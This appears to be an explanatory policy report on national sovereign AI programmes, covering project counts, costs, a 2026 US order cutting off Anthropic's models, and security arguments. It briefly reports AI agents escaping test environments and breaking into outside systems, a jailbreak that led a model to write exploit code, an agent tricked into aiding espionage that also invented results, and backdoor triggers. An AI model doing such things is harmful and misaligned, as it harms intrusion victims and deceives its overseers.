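# Why States Build Their Own Frontier AI Programmes Despite Accidents Abroad

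## What a sovereign AI programme is, and how many countries have one

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to bring AI computing power, models or data under national control. Dozens of governments fund one, and they continued to do so through 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) from leading American companies got out of their test environments and broke into outside systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed the first publicly known case on 21 July, according to the Center for New American Security's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Two months later, President Emmanuel Macron of France invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and money to reduce their dependence on the United States and China, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses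 aren’t*.

A visible accident is an unintended harmful event that becomes publicly known outside the country or company where it began. Such accidents did not stop other governments from building their own AI systems, perhaps partly because those systems are usually much more modest than the ones that escaped control.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Making one starts with compute, which comes from data centres holding thousands of specialised chips. According to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

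The developer then trains the model on an enormous amount of text and other material, which it runs through the model in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the next piece of material a little better. In South Korea, a consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). This took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips from the American company Nvidia. Anyone who has the trained weights and enough compute can run the model.

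Most makers of frontier models keep the weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to the maker's data centres, so the maker or its government can end the service at any time. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes one such supplier cut-off in June 2026, when the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models from foreign users. The government later lifted the order. Other makers publish the weights of some models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, adapt them and run them without the maker's permission.

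A government that wants control can look for it at several points along this chain. It can put compute on its own soil, as Abu Dhabi has done with a government AI cloud that has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Oracle, an American company, operates it. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that building national data centres of this sort still leaves a country dependent on American technology, because it "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. According to the Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies*, the phrase "sovereign AI" became common after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared at a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs it.

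A government can also try to hold a model. The cheap way is to take an open-weight model and train it a little further on local data, which is called fine-tuning. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 use the Llama family from the American company Meta. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker decides, but the next version may never be released openly. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift post by one of the CNAS index's authors, reports that Meta has judged one of its newer models, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that the Chinese firm Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. The expensive way is to train a model from scratch, without using anyone else's weights.

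Data is another layer of sovereignty. Many governments require companies to store certain records inside the country, but Singh and Sengupta warn that this gives less control than it seems to, since a foreign firm may still manage and process data stored on a local server. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds two further layers, the applications that use models and the people able to build them. Governments have fewer ready ways to influence these layers, and less information about them. Stanford HAI found little comparable data across countries on whether governments favour domestic AI when they buy.

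### The count

CNAS keeps a public index of sovereign AI projects. The August 2026 edition lists 184 projects in 67 countries, in addition to those of the European Union. Ten countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, entered the list for the first time. Governments launched 41 projects in the first half of 2026, a fifth fewer than the 51 launched in the previous six months. CNAS sees continuing momentum because 41 is more than the total for all of 2024, but two half-years are too few to tell a slowdown from the usual variation in government announcements.

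Governments mostly buy computing power. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the new projects, up from 62 per cent in the previous half-year. Across the whole index, infrastructure accounts for 59 per cent, models for 32 per cent and data for 9 per cent.

These numbers depend on the rules in the methods memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). A project must have material government support, meaning both a document (a law, a contract or a signed agreement) and a contribution such as money, land or computing time. It must also have an explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset. Where the budget is public, the minimum is $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. Where it is not, the researchers judge the project's scale from its hardware and other signs. The index excludes purchases of ordinary commercial AI services, as well as the United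 States and China.

The index counts projects regardless of size, so a $2 million cluster and Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud each add one to the total. It includes projects that have only been announced, and CNAS cautions that some of these may never materialise. The total's steep climb from a single project in January 2023 is partly due to the rule that a project must have been announced, become active or received new AI investment after 1 December 2022. A project must also have an explicit strategic aim, and this requirement matters most for studying motives. The index would leave out a government that built the same data centre but said nothing about national interests, so it cannot show how often governments use strategic language when they build AI.

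CNAS planned to update its index quarterly, but on 19 November 2026 the August edition was still the latest, and its data stop in June. Every project in it therefore predates OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. The index shows that a great many governments were building when the news came, but we need the budgets and decisions of the following months to tell whether they continued.

Funding is far more concentrated than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These sums combine plans, signed contracts and money already spent. *Who controls data controls the future* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, cites a forecast that worldwide spending on sovereign AI will pass $100 billion in 2026. That would be about a third of the $285.9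 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

### How far from the frontier

"Sovereign" describes who controls an AI system, while "frontier" describes how capable it is. Politicians often treat the two as the same, and many programmes that promise national strength in AI are partly sovereign but not frontier.

CNAS reports that about 40 per cent of all national model projects are built from scratch, a new high. The index's own page lists 21 from-scratch projects among roughly 63, which is nearer a third, presumably because the two figures use different denominators. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 170 sovereign language models in over 55 countries, 56 per cent of them adapted from foreign ones, according to Financiarul's *56% dintre modelele AI suverane pornesc de la tehnologii străine*. Counterpoint's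 total is much higher, perhaps because one project can yield several models, but its split between adapting and building is not very different.

None of the from-scratch models in the CNAS index is close to the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (also called weights), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Size is a crude guide to ability, but the sovereign models also appear to use much less computation in training. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per token for each parameter in use. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for any one token, so a single pass through its 10 trillion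 training tokens would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of 10^26. This estimate is rough, and A.X K1 is one of the larger sovereign models.

A government that wants capability more than ownership would usually do better to download an open-weight model than to train its own. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The drawback is that some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including the leader in that cyber comparison and Kimi K3, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) placed in the top tier worldwide. Alibaba's Qwen models already underlie national projects in Egypt,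 Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

Models weaker than those at the frontier can still be worth having. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's larger models. Ticino needed a competent translator that it could run itself, so it had little need for a frontier model.

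The gap also affects how a government interprets an accident. The most advanced companies built the agents that escaped in 2026, so a ministry paying for a supercomputer or a translation model can reasonably regard the escape as a problem with someone else's technology. This is an inference, and it is weaker for programmes that aim at the frontier or plan to run frontier-class weights on their new machines.

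### Who builds what, and why

The United States and China are producer states because their firms make the frontier models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts their shares of the world's AI compute at 75 and 15 per cent respectively. Every other country is a dependent state, in that it must obtain frontier models from abroad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own.

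CNAS names India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan as dependent states active at every layer, with compute, model and data programmes all in operation. India has 11 projects, more than any other country, and added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, after it hosted an international AI summit in February. States that are active at every layer are not necessarily strong at every layer. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by their weight in the world's AI supply chain instead of by government projects, and it lists Taiwan as a specialist in a single layer, computing hardware, on which the producer states themselves rely.

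At the other end, about 27 countries, or 40 per cent of the index, have just one project. Some of these projects may be first steps, and others may be the whole programme. The remaining countries have several projects but not the full range, and the boundaries between the groups are unclear. For example, CNAS does not name Japan or the United Arab Emirates among its full-range countries, though together they account for most of the disclosed funding.

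CSET groups states' motives for building their own AI into three kinds. National interest covers security and prosperity, including the protection of domestic industries and jobs. Technological sovereignty means control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and freedom from reliance on foreign suppliers. Soft power is influence through culture, values and technical standards. CSET assigns France mainly to technological sovereignty, Singapore to soft power, the United States and China to national interest, and India to all three. It bases this on national documents and leaders' statements, which is the usual method but a fallible one, because a minister asking for money has an incentive to pick the motive that sounds best. Budgets and design choices offer a partial check. A country that trains its own weaker model when it could adapt a stronger foreign one is giving up performance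 for control, which it would be less likely to do if it didn't value control. Motives can also overlap within one project. The developers of A.X K1 write that they want to reduce reliance on foreign models, while the government programme that funded it serves South Korea's goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers.

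## Fear of being cut off by a foreign supplier

A government has the strongest reason to rely less on foreign AI if it expects to lose access one day. For years this risk was hypothetical. Then, in June 2026, the United States barred foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from two of the best American models.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to point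 out weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let foreign nationals in any country use either model, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

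The government and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved also came to see the document that had prompted the alarm as misleading.

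An American outlet, citing an anonymous source, reported that a group with links to the Chinese government had obtained access to Mythos 5. cep's *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5* points out that this would help to explain why the order covered the restricted model as well as the public one. Foreign governments could not judge any of this, because Washington had published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

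Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still talking to the government about its foreign partners.

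Anthropic promised to let the government test important new models before release, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated all this in private, which leaves the next company without guidance. Allied governments also can't tell what would lead to another cut-off.

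### Why lawyers called the order new

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. It had done this fairly regularly for chip sales to China, according to Just Security. But Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model before this letter.

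An exported chip physically leaves the country, but when a person in Paris uses Fable 5, only questions and answers cross the border. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treating this exchange as a release of the technology stretches the export rules considerably, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The same rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the argument the department might make that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation.

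The Commerce Department's past advice also counts against it. Between 2009 and 2014 it issued three opinions under which using a program remotely is not an export, and the software industry still relies on them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The law firm also found it unprecedented that the department used a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

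One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. But the order's weak legal basis offers a dependent state little reassurance, because the models became unavailable within hours and a court takes far longer to rule.

### Europe's reactions

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more control over its technology. The Commission had already presented a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. Only about a tenth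 of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The cut-off strengthened the Commission's case for its existing plan, which was still largely a statement of intent.

President Macron of France raised the matter at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. He welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also sought a way to bring the strongest American models to Europe through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He seems to have wanted access to American models more than a French alternative.

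The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published an open-weight model that it marketed as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats these announcements as responses to the order, but a large model can't be trained overnight, so the order can only have affected the timing and the advertising.

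In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers agreed that the episode was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning a joint European investment like the one that created the aircraft maker. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe needed several developers, because nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their model weights.

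Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute opposed spending more on European models because he did not believe they could compete with Mythos or Fable. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts instead. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen described how hard building would be, saying that Mistral, the leading French developer, had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and the power stations to supply them.

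French politicians from the far right to the far left took the order as proof that Washington held a "kill switch" over Europe. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that they misread it. According to press reports, the US government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, Americans included, and resorted to export law because it had no other quick legal tool. Export law applies to foreigners, so the order did too. In Christakis's view, Europe was not the target, and its politicians should not base a case for sovereignty on the claim that it was.

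### Why an ally's promises do not settle the fear

A government that depends on American models could worry about being cut off whatever Washington intends, because its weakness lies in where the models are. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of weakness in a 2019 article, calling it "weaponised interdependence". Many global networks run through a few hubs. Banks, for example, depend on a shared messaging system to arrange international payments. A state with legal authority over a hub can order it to exclude someone, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

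*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies this to AI. The hub is a few companies' models and the data centres that serve them. The companies are based in one or two countries and must obey those countries' governments. Businesses that used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same moment as everyone else, because the order bound Anthropic itself. The power to watch also exists, at least in principle. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so a foreign ministry that used the model would have left its questions with an American company for that long.

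If the United States now promised its allies never to do this again, the promise would come from a government whose policy had already changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access to chips, and most other countries faced caps. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing new models, but the Commerce Department issued its compulsory order ten days later.

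The company cannot offer a better guarantee. Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it, and most customers had no remedy under their contracts. A government also has most reason to break a promise of access in a serious crisis, when that promise matters most.

In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Cameron Kerry (2026) compares the June order to the Snowden affair and expects it to add to an old European wish for independence. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama assured the public that the surveillance did not apply to American citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration then declassified documents, appointed independent reviewers and added safeguards for foreigners. But distrust lasted, and the European Union's highest court twice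 struck down agreements on sending data to the United States.

The danger may be limited. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so a long ban would hurt them, and this one ended in less than three weeks. Commercial pressure probably helped to bring the models back, though it had not stopped the government from removing them. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the June ban may be an exception, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked.

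### Galileo

Europe has already built a costly alternative to an American service it could use for free. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its location. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe still paid for its own system, Galileo. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

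Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being cut off was enough to cause this duplication, even between longtime allies. The case suggests that lifting the June order won't end the worry, just as ending the deliberate errors did not persuade Europe to rely on GPS. It is weaker evidence that fear alone makes governments build their own systems, since European manufacturers also stood to gain from the satellite contracts.

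The comparison with Galileo is also a poor guide to whether building will work. Satellite navigation changes slowly, so Europe could aim to match GPS and then maintain its system. A frontier model is out of date within months, so Europe could spend as much on AI as it did on Galileo and still not match American models.

### Chips, and China's response to losing them

China has faced an actual cut-off. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it later extended the limits to countries through which chips might reach China. China already wanted its own chip industry, but the controls made the need more urgent.

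The controls have so far held China back in hardware without stopping its companies from making good models. David Feith, who favours them, told the US Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that China struggled to make advanced chips in large quantities. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cites a Chinese model, released that month and reportedly trained on Chinese chips, that may rival Mythos at cyber tasks. That is doubtful, because in July British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model they had tested, was well behind the best closed models at such tasks. China also had far more to build on than any dependent state.

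China can also cut off other countries. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the overseas deployment of certain models, but not remote use over the internet or technology that is already public. The American order did nearly the reverse by restricting remote use. Under the draft, countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would still have no assurance that Chinese firms will publish the next ones.

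### What building costs and what it buys

Some governments were acting on this fear before June. According to CNAS, the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year because more countries worry that foreign providers may cut them off. A national model or data centre may not remove that risk.

The first obstacle is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski gathered the estimates below, some of them from consultancies, so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

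| What the money buys | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Training one model at the frontier of 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training one model at the frontier of late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | About $40 billion |
| Domestic machines that run existing models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
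| Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a national language or field | Less than $10 million |
| People and facilities to test and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Rising costs make this worse for a newcomer. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continues, a budget that matches the frontier today will cover only a fourteenth of the cost in three years. Shortages of power and money may slow the growth, but a government would still have to keep raising its spending to keep up.

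Older capability, however, gets cheaper quickly. Better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, an eightfold saving in two years even without better chips. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined state can therefore match last year's models at a modest cost.

The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and to build four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American data centre, already has around 550,000, more than all the European sites would have together. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

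Funding national AI projects does not guarantee independence from foreign companies either. Of the national infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index, 63 per cent disclose at least one foreign partner, and about half involve an American company. The share with foreign partners was 69 per cent when CNAS first published the index in April 2026, and roughly half of the projects added since January list no foreign partner, so governments may be choosing domestic partners more often.

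However, the figures understate the dependence. South Korea's A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, but the consortium trained it on Nvidia chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the same pattern in the "sovereign" packages that Washington offers. The buyer decides how to configure the system and which rules govern its use, but the chips, models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

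Depending on a foreign supplier for chips is still less risky than depending on one for a model. A supplier can cut off access to a model immediately, but if it stops selling chips, the ones already in a government's data centre keep working. The government falls behind gradually as its chips age and rivals buy better ones, so building its own model can give it years to find another supplier. Building offers less protection if a foreign company operates the machines, as Oracle does in Abu Dhabi, because the operator can still withdraw.

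Foreign suppliers can attach conditions to chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has an agreement with the United States for a vast data-centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The Emirates gained computing power but gave up some freedom to choose its partners, which is usually considered part of sovereignty.

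### Cheaper forms of protection

The cheapest protection against another cutoff like the one on 12 June is to keep an open-weight model on domestic machines. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 chips to run it. At the price per chip implied by the estimates above, a minimal installation would cost $2 million or $3 million, and a government with many users would need much more. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the government should store the weights itself, since a hosting company can close its service as Anthropic did.

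A stored copy of an open-weight model protects against a sudden shutdown, but it is less capable than the best closed models at the most demanding work, above all in cyber defence. When the British and American testers had Kimi K3 attack a web-browser component in 41 tasks, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so in about 20. American policy could also weaken the protection for governments that use Chinese weights to guard against American pressure. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open weights, but the leading developers of closed models did not sign their statement.

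Röttger's alternative, a contract backed by a threat to restrict trade, is the only option here that aims to keep access to the frontier models themselves. He would tie that access to the data centres that American companies want to build in Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski would ask for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such an agreement has to be with the American government, because a government order overrides a company's promise. The threat would give Washington a reason to keep its word. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so either could harm American interests if Washington broke the agreement. Most countries in the CNAS index have nothing comparable to withhold. Even a state with real leverage could lose access in an emergency, when Washington might decide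 to accept the consequences.

Countries too small to build alone can share. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the cut-off that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If ten states split a cluster of 100,000 chips equally, each would pay between $300 million and $500 million, going by the estimates above. This would solve the problem of scale, but they would still have to import the chips, and each would depend on the others, particularly the state hosting the machines. They would need to agree in advance who gets computing time in a crisis, or they would risk being cut off by one another.

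Britain has been considering a model of its own. In November 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a roadmap for a medium-sized British model. This would be more ambitious than adapting another developer's weights but less ambitious than racing the American companies. The falling cost of matching older models strengthens the case for it. So does the view of Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, who prefers smaller, more efficient models and doubts that a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of an all-out race.

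Britain has some of what it would need to build its own frontier AI. A group of British firms is already building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and plans to release it in late 2026. But Isambard-AI draws about five megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030.

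Unlike a stored copy, a medium-sized model of its own would protect Britain if foreign companies stopped publishing new weights, because Britain would have people who knew how to train a successor. It would still need foreign chips, and its banks and hospitals would still want the strongest American models for the hardest problems. Woodward and Rogoyski think that Britain cannot secure continued access to those models on its own, and that for a country with its resources the remaining risk is mainly a matter for diplomacy. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer state, to keep an open-weight model at home as a fallback, and to rehearse the switch regularly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave American security agencies similar instructions to draw on diverse suppliers and keep control of the systems on which their missions depend.

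## Military and cyber security

Governments often justify their AI programmes on national security grounds, but their stated motive may not be the main one. Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to explain why countries built atomic bombs.

### Sagan's three explanations

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) argues that military threats explain some countries' decisions to build nuclear weapons well and others badly, and compares this explanation with two others. For decades, most American policymakers and scholars had thought it obvious that a country builds nuclear weapons when it faces a military threat it cannot meet in any other way.

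According to the security explanation, a rival's nuclear weapons, or the fear of them, make a state build its own, which then frightens the next neighbour. A state too weak to build them relies on an ally's weapons and worries whether the ally would use them. According to the domestic politics explanation, some groups, such as scientists in state laboratories, parts of the armed forces and some politicians, gain from a weapons programme even if the country does not, so they talk up foreign threats to win support. According to the norms explanation, leaders want nuclear weapons because they believe a modern great power has them, much as small, poor countries run national airlines that make little commercial sense.

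Sagan wrote about weapons, but his explanations also lead to different predictions about AI.

| Explanation | Which countries build | What they buy | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Those with a dangerous rival and no ally they fully trust | What their armed forces and cyber defenders need | When the threat fades or an ally offers reliable access |
| Domestic politics | Those where laboratories, companies or ministries gain from the spending | What those groups make or run | When the groups lose influence |
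| Norms | Many countries at once, whatever their enemies | Things other countries notice, such as a model with a national name | When restraint earns more respect than building |

Sagan distrusted the two kinds of evidence that historians most often used for the security explanation. Leaders' accounts are suspect because leaders want to appear to have acted in the national interest. Timing is weak evidence too, because a historian who looks for a threat just before a decision will usually find one. South Africa's president said in 1993 that his country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. But South African scientists had begun the research in 1971, and the prime minister had approved building nuclear explosive devices in 1974.

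Sagan looked instead at who took part in the decision and whether countries under similar threat did the same. Indira Gandhi's government told India's defence minister about the 1974 nuclear test only ten days beforehand, which suggests that military need was not the main reason for the test. France built a bomb, but West Germany, Italy and Sweden did not, although they faced much the same Soviet threat. Niv Farago (2025) has since defended the security explanation, arguing that domestic politics and norms matter but are shaped by underlying threats.

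Security may well explain particular countries' AI programmes or projects, but it can't explain every country in the CNAS index. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI programme belongs to its science ministry, DSIT, which describes it as a venture capital fund backed by the state. DSIT's April 2026 announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, mentions national security alongside growth and jobs. The countries in the index, which range from Papua New Guinea to South Korea, also have very different enemies.

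### Secret work

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files on networks with no connection to the internet. Staff on such a network cannot use a model that runs in an American company's data centre. If they type their question into a connected computer instead, the company receives it. A ministry that wants AI for secret work must therefore run the model on machines it controls. This is the strongest security argument because it does not depend on forecasts of how powerful AI will become.

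Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, is developing Lumen Sovereign, an AI model for customers of this kind that is designed to run entirely inside their own networks. The defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock, Leonardo and Thales have joined the project, as have BT, several large banks and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026). Vodafone followed in July. They signed memoranda of understanding, not purchase contracts, according to Constantin's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). The government is contributing computing time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

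Defence is only one of the model's purposes. Cosine plans to use about a third of the computing time for software engineering and the rest for other work, including cyber security tests, banks' checks for money laundering and the coordination of clinical trials.

Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but its computing budget of 500,000 chip-hours makes that unlikely. That is half the maximum the government offers a single start-up. South Korea's A.X K1, which was far from the frontier, took between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours, though the comparison is rough because the chips may differ. Cosine hopes to save time by enlarging a design that already works. Tech.eu reports that the company will use its own data and not adapt an existing open-source model, so the design may be Cosine's own.

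The project is also running late. In June Cosine aimed to deliver the model by the end of 2026. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* schedules early access for partners for the last quarter of 2026, and the commercial launch and full deployment for the first quarter of 2027. In late October Telefónica Tech, one of the partners, still described the model as under development. Cosine also promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure". That may be true of the model's daily running but not of its hardware, since Isambard-AI uses American chips.

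The need for secrecy is a stronger argument for controlling the machines at home than for building the models there. A ministry can run an open-weight model on a closed network without its queries reaching the developer. The hardware need not be made at home either. France's armed forces ministry set up an agency for defence AI in 2024 and chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with the French company Orange, to supply a supercomputer for classified work. Even Cosine's partner Telefónica Tech accepts, in techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, that not every application needs a sovereign model.

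A ministry might distrust a model that someone else trained, because a hostile developer could train it to misbehave in response to a particular cue, and users would struggle to detect this by testing. Training a model at home lowers the risk but does not remove it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who plant malicious code in public software collections, and that code could end up in the training data of any developer, including a British one.

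### Cyber attack and defence

AI agents can search for weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. If attackers have better agents than defenders, they may break in before anyone repairs the weakness. A government that accepts this reasoning will want its defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', and will worry about any supplier who could cut off access.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. It then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decisions. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The model also exaggerated and invented results, so the operators had to check its output.

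The campaign is good evidence that AI helps attackers, but it does little to show that a target country needs its own model. The group used an American company's commercial product, and a French or Japanese model would not have prevented that. Anthropic could detect and act against the campaign because it controlled the service. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, so governments that release national models openly could make such campaigns harder to detect if the models become capable enough.

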